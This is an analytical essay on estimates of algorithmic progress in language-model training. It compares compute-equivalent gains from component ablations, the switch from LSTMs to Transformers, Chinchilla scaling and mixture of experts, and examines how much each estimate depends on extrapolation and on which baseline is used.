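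The estimate also depends on the definition of D. The main analysis counts the tokens in the training dataset, not the tokens processed during training. Some older models made 100 to 1,000 passes over a small dataset, so their actual training compute was far higher than 6ND. Counting every token processed shortens the halving time to 3.0 months. Assuming a single pass for papers that don't report the number shortens it to 1.7 months, but the 95% interval then includes zero progress. Repeated passes improve a model less and less, and allowing for that gives estimates of 3.4 and 5.8 months. At 3.0 months, the nine-year total would be about 69 billion, so the choice of how to count data can change the total more than a million-fold.

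### Selection bias

The formula also treats all models published on the same date as equally efficient. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines what happens when some developers have better methods than others and choose their training budgets accordingly.

The 22,000x estimate would be too low if the best-funded developers use the most data and, as is commonly suspected, also have the best methods. Their models would do well for both reasons, but the formula includes only the data, so it would overstate the benefit of data and β would come out too high. Each year's improvement in loss would then seem to be worth less extra data, and progress would look too slow. The estimate could instead be too high if developers with better methods were already ahead of their rivals and saw no need to pay for more data, because β would then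 come out too low.

Whitfill simulated the effect using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, with a true growth rate in data efficiency of 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% when better methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they went with less (a correlation of −0.5). Compounded continuously over nine years, the true rate gives a 57x gain, while the two estimates give 4.4x and 4,300x. Whitfill cautions that the size of the effect depends on how much developers are assumed to differ.

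Some evidence suggests that the bias makes progress look too fast. In controlled experiments that keep the method fixed and vary only the amount of data, β is about 0.37, while Whitfill puts the value from Ho and colleagues at about 0.04. If the experimental value is right and the estimated yearly fall in loss is unchanged, the estimated growth rate is about nine times too high. The nine-year total would then be the ninth root of 22,000, or about 3x.

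That figure is probably too pessimistic. Experimental exponents describe how fast the loss approaches the irreducible level E, while the preferred fit sets E to zero. Setting E to zero makes β smaller, but it also shrinks the yearly decline in roughly the same proportion, and the rate of progress depends only on the ratio of the two. Ho and colleagues tested a version with E and got a similar halving time of 5.4 months, but that fit put E at about zero for WikiText-103, so it barely tested the effect of a nonzero E. Ho and colleagues suggest that the gap in exponents arises because about 80% of their models used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOPs, a range in which curves with quite different exponents look alike. Whitfill also calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate, since the two studies differ in many other ways.

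In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson used a later dataset of 809 models and fitted a separate efficiency term for each major developer. They found 7.5x of shared progress, or about 3.5x a year. The separate terms remove the bias from lasting differences between the major developers, but not the bias within a company, where the model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of its compute as the one at the 10th. The estimate also depends on the test. The 7.5x is for MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, and the same method gives 11x on difficult mathematics problems.

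### Post-training and more recent estimates

The 22,000-fold saving covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, which includes fine-tuning on human feedback and the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. These methods can greatly improve a model's answers without lowering its loss on Wikipedia text, so the total saving across all of training should be higher.

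It is hard to say how much higher, because developers publish little about the compute they use for post-training. Anson Ho's February 2026 newsletter lists gains that are usually 5x to 30x for individual post-training techniques and about 10x for early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests. It also cites Anthropic's estimate of 3x a year, which the company calls informal and does not explain.

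Ho's review covers four studies of yearly progress, whose ranges together span about 1.1x to 300x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a more direct method, fitting a line for each level of capability through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The fourth study is by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

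| Study | Main estimate per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3x | 2x–40x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 2x–50x |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16x (median) or 60x (weighted mean) | 2x–200x, around an overall guess of 20x |

The line-fitting method can produce absurd results when few models are available. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A line fitted to these two models would imply a fivefold saving per month, which compounds to 244-million-fold per year.

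Ho's best guess is a gain of about 10x a year for all of training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his numbers might change from day to day. He still believes in gains of several-fold a year, because different methods all support them and they fit with results from image recognition and statements from AI companies. He also compares gpt-oss-20b, a small 2025 model from OpenAI, with GPT-3 from 2020. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scored far higher on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. Ho derives a gain of 2–5x a year from this comparison.

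The four studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they share many problems, including uncertain compute figures and too few models. Developers may also have tuned newer models for the benchmarks. The comparison with GPT-3 is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on a trend fitted across many developers, though it still rests on one benchmark. Ho also points out a problem with his own guess of 10x a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make the newer model's methods about a million times more efficient, even though the two designs are fairly similar. He suspects that better training data explains much of the gain.

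The difference between these rates matters for rules based on a compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses how governments could restrain AI development, cites a range of 3x to 60x a year. If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOPs today, a developer could reach it with 10²⁵ in about two years at 3x a year, or in about seven months at 60x.

### Compute multipliers and double counting

One of the company statements that Ho relies on is *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei described progress as a series of "compute multipliers". A 2x multiplier, for example, lets a developer reach a given score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes one of about 2x, and once in a while one of about 10x. He guessed that the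 combined rate was about 4x a year. One 2x multiplier and four 1.2x multipliers in a year would produce that rate if their savings multiply fully.

Amodei compares the 4x with his OpenAI team's earlier estimate of 1.68x a year, which matches the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers. He says the older figure "doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account", and he includes both new generations of chips and more efficient use of existing chips among the things that shift the cost curve. His 4x therefore seems to be a saving in money, while the 3x from Ho and colleagues is a saving in FLOPs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by 1.49x a year since 2023. If Amodei's 4x includes a hardware gain of that size, all other improvements account for about 2.7x a year.

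Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that figures like Amodei's count some gains twice. One of his examples concerns utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% utilization and then doubles their number. Moving data between chips is harder in the larger cluster, so utilization falls to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. Their work makes the new cluster 1.5x faster, but the company has only twice the useful compute it started with, because it has twice as many chips at the same utilization. Counting 2x for the chips and another 1.5x for the engineering would wrongly give 3x.

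His other example is a new chip that can calculate with less precise numbers. Engineers adapt the training method so that the model tolerates the lower precision, and the cost falls by a factor of 1.3. The chip's higher rated speed at low precision already includes that gain, so counting it as both better hardware and a better algorithm would overstate it as 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69x.

Gains of this kind are also limited, because utilization can't exceed 100%. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed published utilization figures for large training runs, from 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019 to 39% for Llama 4 in 2025, with a high of 55% in between. The highest figure is less than twice the lowest. Engineers may do a lot of valuable work just to keep utilization steady as clusters grow, but that work can't produce a saving that multiplies every year.

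Byrnes is less convincing on the size of the total that Amodei's statement implies. He puts it at 3,000x or more over seven years, but attributes less than 10x to improvements in the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Other commenters replied that Amodei gave 4x a year only as the current rate and said that progress had sped up. If the rate rose steadily from 1.68x a year in 2020 to 4x in 2025, the total for those five years would be about 120x. Byrnes answers that three of the rare 10x multipliers would already make 1,000x. That holds only if there were three and they multiply fully, and Amodei's essay gives no evidence of either.

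The double-counting objection doesn't apply to the 22,000x, because restoring utilization or buying better chips doesn't change the number of FLOPs. It matters when someone multiplies an algorithmic rate by hardware growth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines annual growth of 1.5x in compute per dollar, 2.5x in spending, and a further gain from better algorithms to get about 10x a year. That leaves about 2.7x for the algorithms, in line with the estimates based on FLOPs. Using Amodei's 4x instead would give 15x, but if the 4x already includes better chips, the correct product is 2.5 × 4 = 10x. Counting the 1.5x twice would inflate a five-year total almost eightfold.

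## Testing old and new Transformer components separately and together

The 22,000-fold estimate has no breakdown by technique. Gundlach and colleagues tested several of the changes behind it by building a small modern Transformer and replacing its parts with older versions, first one at a time and then all at once. The joint saving was far below the product of the separate savings, though much of that gap may come from how they estimated the joint saving from their data.

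### One component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues used a model with 3.6 million parameters, trained on C4, a large collection of web text. They trained each version on 20 tokens per parameter, or 72 million tokens, which takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. The largest training runs today use more than ten billion times as much. For each altered model, they tried three learning rates (about 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01) and searched further if the middle one, their default, wasn't the best. Their target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered model could reach. This is a perplexity of about 200, so the models are very weak.

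A Transformer layer has an attention step, in which tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. The original 2017 Transformer normalized (rescaled) the values after each step, while most newer models normalize them before it. RMSNorm is a simpler normalization that doesn't subtract the mean. Rotary encoding represents each token's position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, whereas the original design added sine-wave patterns to the tokens. SwiGLU is a formula in the feed-forward step that uses one part of the signal to control how much of another part passes through.

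| Older part | Newer part | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization after each step | Normalization before each step | 1.87x |
| Sine-wave position encoding | Rotary encoding | 1.44x |
| GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17x |
| LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09x |
| Inverse square-root learning-rate schedule | Cosine learning-rate schedule | under 1.05x |

These savings are mostly smaller than the ones inventors report. Gundlach and colleagues found that papers proposing a technique give much higher estimates than later papers that include it as one benchmark among several. They also expect the gain from rotary encoding to depend on input length, so 1.44x may not hold for models with long inputs.

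### All the components together

Gundlach and colleagues then built a "Retro" Transformer by reverting four components to older versions: the activation formula, the position encoding, the schedule, and the normalization (both its placement and its type). The first four savings in the table multiply to 3.43x, and a gain of about 3% from the schedule would bring the product to the published 3.55x. The measured saving from all the changes together was only 1.33x.

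They made the same comparison for the whole path from an LSTM to the modern Transformer. Multiplying the steps gives 21.7x, but the measured saving was 7.9x. This adds little independent evidence, because the path consists of the step from the LSTM to the Retro model followed by the same four changes. Dividing 21.7 by 3.55 gives 6.1x for the LSTM step, and dividing 7.9 by 1.33 gives 5.9x. Nearly all of the second gap is therefore the first gap again. (The saving over the LSTM also grows with the size of the training run, so 7.9x applies only to very small models.)

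Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by comparing the model to a car. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because it doesn't fit the parts around it. Someone who tested each old part this way would count the poor fit against the part and overestimate how much its modern replacement had improved the car.

This account must hold in a strong form to explain the published numbers. Moving normalization back to its old place raised the compute needed by 1.87x, but reverting everything raised it by only 1.33x. So when normalization is in the old place, switching the other parts to their old versions must make the model about 1.4x more efficient, even though each of those switches alone makes the modern model less efficient. That could happen if old-style normalization works well with the old schedule, for example. To check, someone would have to train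 the models in between, starting from the Retro version and adding one modern part at a time.

Overlap between the techniques can't be the cause, because it makes the product of separate ablations too low, not too high.

Poor tuning could better explain the gap. Searching over learning rates doesn't adjust the warm-up period, the initial weights or the batch size, and if those suit the modern parts, each old part will look worse than it is. The Retro model would have the same problem, though, so tuning explains the gap only if that model was tuned better than the single ablations. It may have been, since Gundlach and colleagues chose learning rates for their larger set of experiments by a different procedure.

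The choice of target loss probably matters less. The Retro and modern models improve at nearly the same rate as compute grows, so their joint saving should be similar at a lower loss. Gundlach and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the individual savings don't depend on scale either. That is plausible, but one component's saving could grow while another's shrinks, leaving the total unchanged.

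### Fitted lines and training curves

The estimated savings depend considerably on how the models are compared. Gundlach and colleagues trained Retro, modern and LSTM models of many sizes and, for each type, fitted a line through the best loss at each compute budget. The distances between these lines give joint savings of 1.33x for the four changes and 7.9x for the whole path. In a footnote, they compare individual training curves instead and get 2.7x and 5.9x.

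They ran these scaling experiments for whole models and for the optimizer, but not for the other components, so the factors behind the 3.55x presumably come from individual training curves. The like-for-like comparison is then between 3.55x and 2.7x. For the LSTM path, the first step based on training curves is 5.9/2.7, or about 2.2x, and multiplying it by 3.55x gives 7.8x.

| Path to the modern Transformer | Joint saving read from | Product | Joint saving | Overstatement |
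|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Retro | Fitted lines | 3.55x | 1.33x | 2.7x |
| From Retro | Training curves | 3.55x | 2.7x | 1.3x |
| From LSTM | Fitted lines | 21.7x | 7.9x | 2.7x |
| From LSTM | Training curves | 7.8x | 5.9x | 1.3x |

When measured from training curves, the components together still save less than the product of their separate savings, but only slightly. The odd result about old components helping each other also disappears, since 2.7x is more than any single component saves.

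Measurement error could account for the smaller gap. With the exponent of 0.093 given earlier, an overstatement of 1.3x corresponds to an error of about 2.6% in the reducible loss, spread over half a dozen measurements. An overstatement of 2.7x would take an error of nearly 10%, which is hard to attribute to chance. But a fitted line can be systematically wrong, especially near or beyond the end of its data. In the first version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the lines to points above 10¹⁶ FLOPs but placed the LSTM comparison at this loss at about 10¹⁵ FLOPs. If the latest version does the same, the 1.33x is an extrapolation. The fitted saving over the LSTM also rose from 6.28x to 7.9x between the two versions, while the figure from training curves stayed at 5.9x.

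The choice affects the rest of their work because they use the interaction result to scale down the components' total when they add up a decade of progress. They divide the smaller total among the components in proportion to the logarithms of their separate savings. With a total of 1.33x, normalization placement gets 1.15x and rotary encoding gets 1.09x; with 2.7x, they get 1.63x and 1.33x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an analysis of what such results mean for AI policy, cites the 1.3x as evidence that techniques with a constant saving matter less than one might imagine, but that evidence is weaker if the right figure is 2.7x.

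### Stacking techniques on small GPT-2 models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a team at the University of Chicago did the opposite and added techniques to a simpler baseline. They used nanoGPT, an open-source version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained every model for 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what the full-size version needs to converge. The target was the baseline's final loss, so a technique that reached it in 25,000 steps had a CEG of 2.

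The team compared compute-dependent techniques with compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any scale. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, explains in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that they chose techniques that kept reappearing in successive model families and that they had the resources to test. The compute-independent techniques were layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention. The compute-dependent ones were sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing stored data within the attention step.

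| Technique | 50M parameters | 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| Product of these three | 3.65x | 1.92x |
| These three together | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |

At both model sizes, the joint saving is about 95% of the product of the separate savings, so the savings very nearly multiply. FlashAttention shouldn't affect the loss, so the 6% gain it showed in the smaller model is probably chance and gives a rough idea of the noise. The 5% shortfall from the product is no larger than that. The Chicago team suggest that the strong combined result means the techniques cooperate, but cooperation would make the joint saving larger than the product.

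FlashAttention cut training time from 106 minutes to 83 for the smaller model and from 484 minutes to 320 for the larger, a speedup of 1.3x to 1.5x.

The often-quoted 3.5x saving comes from the smaller model. In a model with about twice as many parameters, the combined saving fell to 1.8x, and both techniques behind it lost much of their advantage. This fits poorly with the label "compute-independent". Two model sizes can't establish a trend, especially since both training runs stopped early, but these results give no reason to expect a 3.5x saving in a large model.

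The results for the compute-dependent techniques are less reliable. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, well below the baseline's 3.542, and multi-query attention reached 3.535. By the team's definition, a technique that beats the target within the allotted steps must have a CEG of at least 1, but the published values are 0.96 and 0.93. If the losses are right, sparse attention was harmful in the small model and clearly helpful in the larger one, which would support the team's distinction better than the published CEGs do.

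For large models, the team used other papers' results to estimate efficiency gains of 20–50x for the Transformer, 4.8–7x for sparse attention and 7–11x for mixture of experts, a design that stores many alternative feed-forward blocks and uses only a few for each token. Josephson concludes that compute-dependent techniques account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. Measured in logarithms, their share is 86–89% based on the team's estimates.

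The figure for mixture of experts is also very uncertain. The upper value of 11x comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways and were trained on different chips. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed other comparisons and settled on at most 2x. Forethought cites two other studies, which reported gains of 7x at 10²² FLOPs and 20x at only 10²⁰ FLOPs. In both studies, the gain grows with compute.

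### Pairs of changes in larger models

All of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones people use. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens to test 19 variations on a standard modern Transformer. They used the same training recipe throughout and kept the FLOPs per step equal to within 0.13%. They measured the average score on 12 benchmarks, so their results show whether gains in accuracy add up, not whether compute savings multiply.

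Two of the changes were tested both separately and together. QK-Norm normalizes the vectors that attention compares, and selective attention trains the model to ignore distracting tokens. QK-Norm alone raised the average score by 0.53 percentage points and selective attention alone by 0.45, but the two together raised it by only 0.23. In models with 3 billion parameters, QK-Norm alone raised it by 1.39 points, selective attention alone by 1.07, and the two together by 1.18.

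Scores vary by chance between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.21 points for the 1.2-billion-parameter baseline. The joint gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains by about twice the noise expected in such a comparison at the smaller size, and by about three times at the larger size if the noise there is similar, so the two changes probably overlap. It is unclear whether the pair is worse than QK-Norm alone, because that difference is small enough to be chance. Zhao and colleagues didn't retune the recipe for any model, so the combination might do better with its own settings.

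Their results show two further limits of the small ablations. The first is the use of loss as the target. Replacing the standard attention formula with a sigmoid, which scores each token independently of the others, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 points. Gundlach and colleagues and the Chicago team measured only loss, so their savings may not carry over to benchmark scores.

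The other concerns the most valuable component in the first table, the placement of normalization. HybridNorm normalizes before attention but after the feed-forward step. It was one of only two changes whose gain at 1.2 billion parameters remained significant after a strict correction for testing so many. At 3 billion parameters, all three attempts at training collapsed between training steps 2,800 and 3,500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of normalizing after a step rather than before it, which gets worse as networks get deeper. With that recipe, the larger HybridNorm model can't reach any useful target, so the compute saved by normalizing before the feed-forward step instead can't be expressed as a finite factor at that size.

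## From LSTMs to Transformers: savings that grow with the size of the training run

The component changes in the last section save far too little compute to explain a 22,000-fold total. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and estimate the total saving at 3,360-fold for the largest training runs of 2023. Nearly all of that estimate comes from extending lines fitted to small models far beyond the data.

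### Two curves with different slopes

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer can look back directly at every earlier token in its input. Gundlach and colleagues trained modern Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11.2 million, using 40 tokens of web text per parameter. They tuned the learning rate at four or more sizes of each type, with equal effort for both, and used the trend to set it at the other sizes.

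The fitted exponent is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so ten times more compute removes 14% of the LSTM's reducible loss and 19% of the Transformer's. The Transformer's compute saving therefore grows from 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 to 29x at a loss of 4.4. Changing the optimizer or reverting the smaller components had little effect on the exponent.

The Transformer's exponent has some outside support, because an earlier study with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) found values from 0.092 to 0.106. The LSTM's exponent of 0.067 has no comparable check, because Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how LSTMs scale.

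The LSTM's results also depend heavily on its settings. Developers used to train LSTMs with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to prevent memorization. Turning it off lowered the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. With an exponent of 0.067, that is equivalent to using about 8x as much compute, which matches the Transformer's advantage at the easier target. Changing other settings might help larger LSTMs as much and make their curve steeper. But the LSTM in these experiments had a newer optimizer and learning-rate schedule than developers had in 2012, so the saving over a real 2012 system could be larger.

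### Whose budget stays fixed

The growth of the saving follows from the two exponents. At equal loss, the reducible losses are equal:

K_L / C_L^0.067 = K_T / C_T^0.093

C_L and C_T are the training compute of the LSTM and the Transformer, and K_L and K_T are constants. Solving for C_L gives a value proportional to C_T^(0.093/0.067), or C_T^1.388. The CEG, C_L/C_T, therefore grows as C_T^0.388, or equivalently as C_L^0.280.

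In the fits, a loss of 5.3 takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs with the Transformer and 1.4 × 10¹⁶ with the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs as the budget of the largest 2023 runs. If the Transformer has that budget, it has about 7.1 million times the compute it needs for a loss of 5.3, and the CEG is 7.9 × (7.1 million)^0.388, or about 3,600x. If the LSTM has that budget, the ratio is about 900,000, and the CEG is 7.9 × 900,000^0.280, or about 365x.

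| Model with the fixed budget | LSTM's compute | Transformer's compute | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.3 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 365x |
| Transformer | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²² | 3,600x |

Both results are correct, but they differ in which model's compute is held fixed at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. If an LSTM is trained with that much compute, a Transformer could reach the same loss with 365 times less. Matching a Transformer trained with that much would take an LSTM 3,600 times more. The two numbers would be the same if the exponents were equal, which is why earlier estimates could ignore the distinction.

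The paper formally defines the CEG function with the older method's budget held fixed, which gives 365x. Its published total is far too large for this definition and fits only if the newer method's budget is held fixed instead.

### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a training budget. The same compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, and demonstrated it with a model called Chinchilla. Later studies attributed Kaplan's result to the small size of the test models, a warm-up period of constant length,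 and the omission of the parameters that turn tokens into numbers.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving without training any models. They assumed Hoffmann's fitted loss formula was correct and used it to compute the loss that Kaplan's rule would give at each compute budget. They then calculated how much compute the Chinchilla rule needs to reach the same loss. Their formulas give the following values.

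| Training FLOPs | Kaplan's rule | Chinchilla rule | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.7M parameters, 960M tokens | 10M parameters, 170M tokens | 2.6x |
| 10¹⁹ | 270M parameters, 6.2B tokens | 230M parameters, 7.3B tokens | 1.0x |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50B parameters, 43B tokens | 5.8B parameters, 370B tokens | 3.7x |
| 10²³ | 220B parameters, 75B tokens | 15B parameters, 1.1T tokens | 7.3x |

Kaplan's rule makes models too small at low compute budgets and too large at high ones. The two rules nearly agree at around 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so a comparison near that budget would show practically no saving from switching. The saving grows as the budget moves away from that point in either direction.

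The 3.7x estimate is much larger than the saving of up to 1.6x that Ho and colleagues calculated. The 3.7x estimate assumes that developers before 2022 followed Kaplan's rule exactly. Those who used somewhat smaller models and more text had less to gain from the correction.

### How the parts make 3,360x

The total for 2023 is the product of three factors: 352x for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers with Kaplan's proportions, 3.7x for the Chinchilla correction, and 2.6x for changes whose saving doesn't depend on scale. The last factor combines about 1.3x for the smaller components with an assumed 2x for mixture of experts. The rounded factors multiply to about 3,390x, close to the published 3,360x.

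This total already includes the Chinchilla correction. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the whole step from the LSTM to their Retro Transformer, which already has sensible proportions, then divided by 3.7 to find how much a Kaplan-style Transformer would have achieved. Multiplying the first two factors therefore just returns the original estimate of about 1,300x. The division also mixes the two conventions, because the 3.7x was calculated with the older rule's budget fixed. If the Chinchilla-style model has the fixed budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs instead, the same formulas give about 7x, which would leave about 180x for the switch from LSTMs.

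Multiplying the 1,300x by the 1.3x for smaller components gives about 1,700x for a modern Transformer without mixture of experts. The fitted lines for the LSTM and the modern Transformer imply 3,600x, about twice as much. The difference may arise because the published total is calculated via the Retro model and assumes that the Retro model's 1.3x disadvantage stays constant. If the Retro model's exponent were 0.089 instead of 0.093, its disadvantage would grow enough to explain the difference. So an exponent difference too small to notice in the experiments can double the total at a large budget.

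The 3,360x is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x it was meant to explain. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates of about 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better tokenizers. If those multiplied fully with the other savings, the total would be about 16,000x. This near match is only weak evidence that the explanation is complete, because the 22,000x is so uncertain.

The figure has also changed between versions of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. At the same budget, the first version gave 6,930x, because it put the switch from LSTMs at 725x instead of 352x. The abstract listed by ICML still gives 6,930x. For a budget of about 10²³ FLOPs, typical of the largest runs in 2025 on the trend used in the paper, the first version gave 21,400x.

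Gains were much smaller for developers with less compute. Forethought reports that the 21,400x gain falls to 155x if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOPs throughout. The halving time for the compute needed then rises from about 7 months to about 13. The text of the first version gives only 20x at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The choice of convention could explain much of the difference between 155x and 20x too. In the current fits, switching from an LSTM to a modern Transformer reduces the compute needed by about 91x if the Transformer's budget is fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and by 26x if the LSTM's budget is fixed there instead.

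### How far the lines extend beyond the data

Epoch AI's newsletter describes the paper as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", from experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOPs to budgets of 10²³. The LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The convention behind the published total requires an even longer extrapolation, because an LSTM would need 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match the 2023 Transformer. The LSTM's line therefore has to stay straight for almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the study.

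In their sensitivity analysis, Gundlach and colleagues got totals from 485x to 35,860x with one way of anchoring the fitted lines, and from 17x to 2.16 million with another. A 10% error in the LSTM's exponent is enough to produce ranges of about this size. If the altered line must still pass through the fitted point at a loss of 5.3, the saving of 3,600x becomes 490x when the exponent is 10% higher and 41,000x when it is 10% lower. If the line instead keeps its constant K_L, the saving ranges from 17x to 2.6 million.

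The narrower range is more informative because the experiments rule out a line with the same K_L and a 10% different exponent. Such a line would miss the LSTM's reducible loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs by more than 20%. But even the narrower range spans a factor of 74, and it still assumes that both curves remain power laws.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* provides a rough check at an intermediate scale, estimating that the Transformer saves 20–50x at around 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At that budget, the fitted lines imply a saving of 49x with the LSTM's compute fixed and about 220x with the Transformer's compute fixed. The estimate supports the claim that the saving grows well beyond 8x, but it is not evidence for a saving in the thousands, and the 220x figure looks too high.

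### Progress measured against different baselines

If a technique's saving grows with compute, developers can appear to make steady algorithmic progress without inventing anything. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of developers who switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only train larger models until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times as large at the 2025 scale as at the 2018 scale, a comparison with LSTMs shows an extra 10x of progress over those seven years, or 39% a year.

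The 22,000x estimate is open to this problem, because the formula behind it credits the Transformer with a single constant gain. (The preprint by Ho and colleagues put that gain at 7.2x, somewhat below the published 9.6x, while Gundlach and colleagues cite them for 60x.)

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical series of modern Transformers that all use mixture of experts and differ only in their training budgets, which follow the growth of the largest real runs. The compute-equivalent gain rises by 63% a year when these models are compared with LSTMs, but stays at 2x when the same models are compared with dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token.

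The published rate is roughly what the fits imply. Frontier training budgets have grown by about 4.2x a year. If the Transformer is given the frontier budget and the LSTM is given enough compute to match its performance, the gain over LSTMs should rise by about 75% a year, since 4.2^0.388 is 1.75. If the LSTM is given the frontier budget instead, the gain should rise by 49% a year.

A growth rate measured from an old baseline is therefore a poor guide to what a developer with a constant budget can expect. Forethought argues that limits on the size of training runs are more effective than the usual figure of 3x efficiency gains a year suggests, because small developers don't receive most of those gains. It adds that the argument is weaker as a forecast, since techniques that work only at very large budgets may remain undiscovered.

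Scale dependence can't explain all recent progress either. Epoch AI's newsletter reported in early 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and gave better data as the more likely cause.

### Mixture of experts

The 0% growth rate depends on the assumption that mixture of experts saves 2x at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer designs may save more at larger scales, but those designs fall outside the period they study, 2012 to 2023.

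Earlier research suggested that the saving from mixture of experts shrinks as models grow. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) attribute that result to two restrictions in the older experiments. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones were undertrained, and every expert was as large as the feed-forward block it replaced. Krajewski and colleagues varied the amount of text and split the experts into smaller ones, activating more of them per token to keep compute about the same.

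The 20x saving at 10²⁰ FLOPs mentioned earlier comes from separate loss formulas for mixture-of-experts and dense models, fitted to more than 100 experiments. The formulas imply a saving of more than 40x at budgets above 10²⁵ FLOPs. The saving grows mainly because mixture-of-experts models benefit more from additional text. The exponent on training tokens is 0.147 for them and 0.127 for dense models.

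These savings are also extrapolations. The largest models in the study had 3.7 billion parameters but used only about 58 million for each token, so even their longest runs took less than 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The savings also grow slowly. A saving that doubles while compute rises 100,000-fold grows by about 9% a year at the recent growth rate of frontier training compute. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow almost 90-fold over the same range.

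*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower estimate and tests it with a larger model. The team at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. The saving grew as a power law in compute and was larger when the model used a smaller share of its experts for each token. For a design with 3.1% of its experts active, the team predicted a saving of more than 7x at 10²² FLOPs.

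To check the prediction, the researchers trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss and slightly better benchmark scores with about a seventh of the training compute. This is much stronger evidence than a fitted line, because both models were trained at close to the predicted scale. It confirms the size of the saving at that scale, but not how fast the saving grows.

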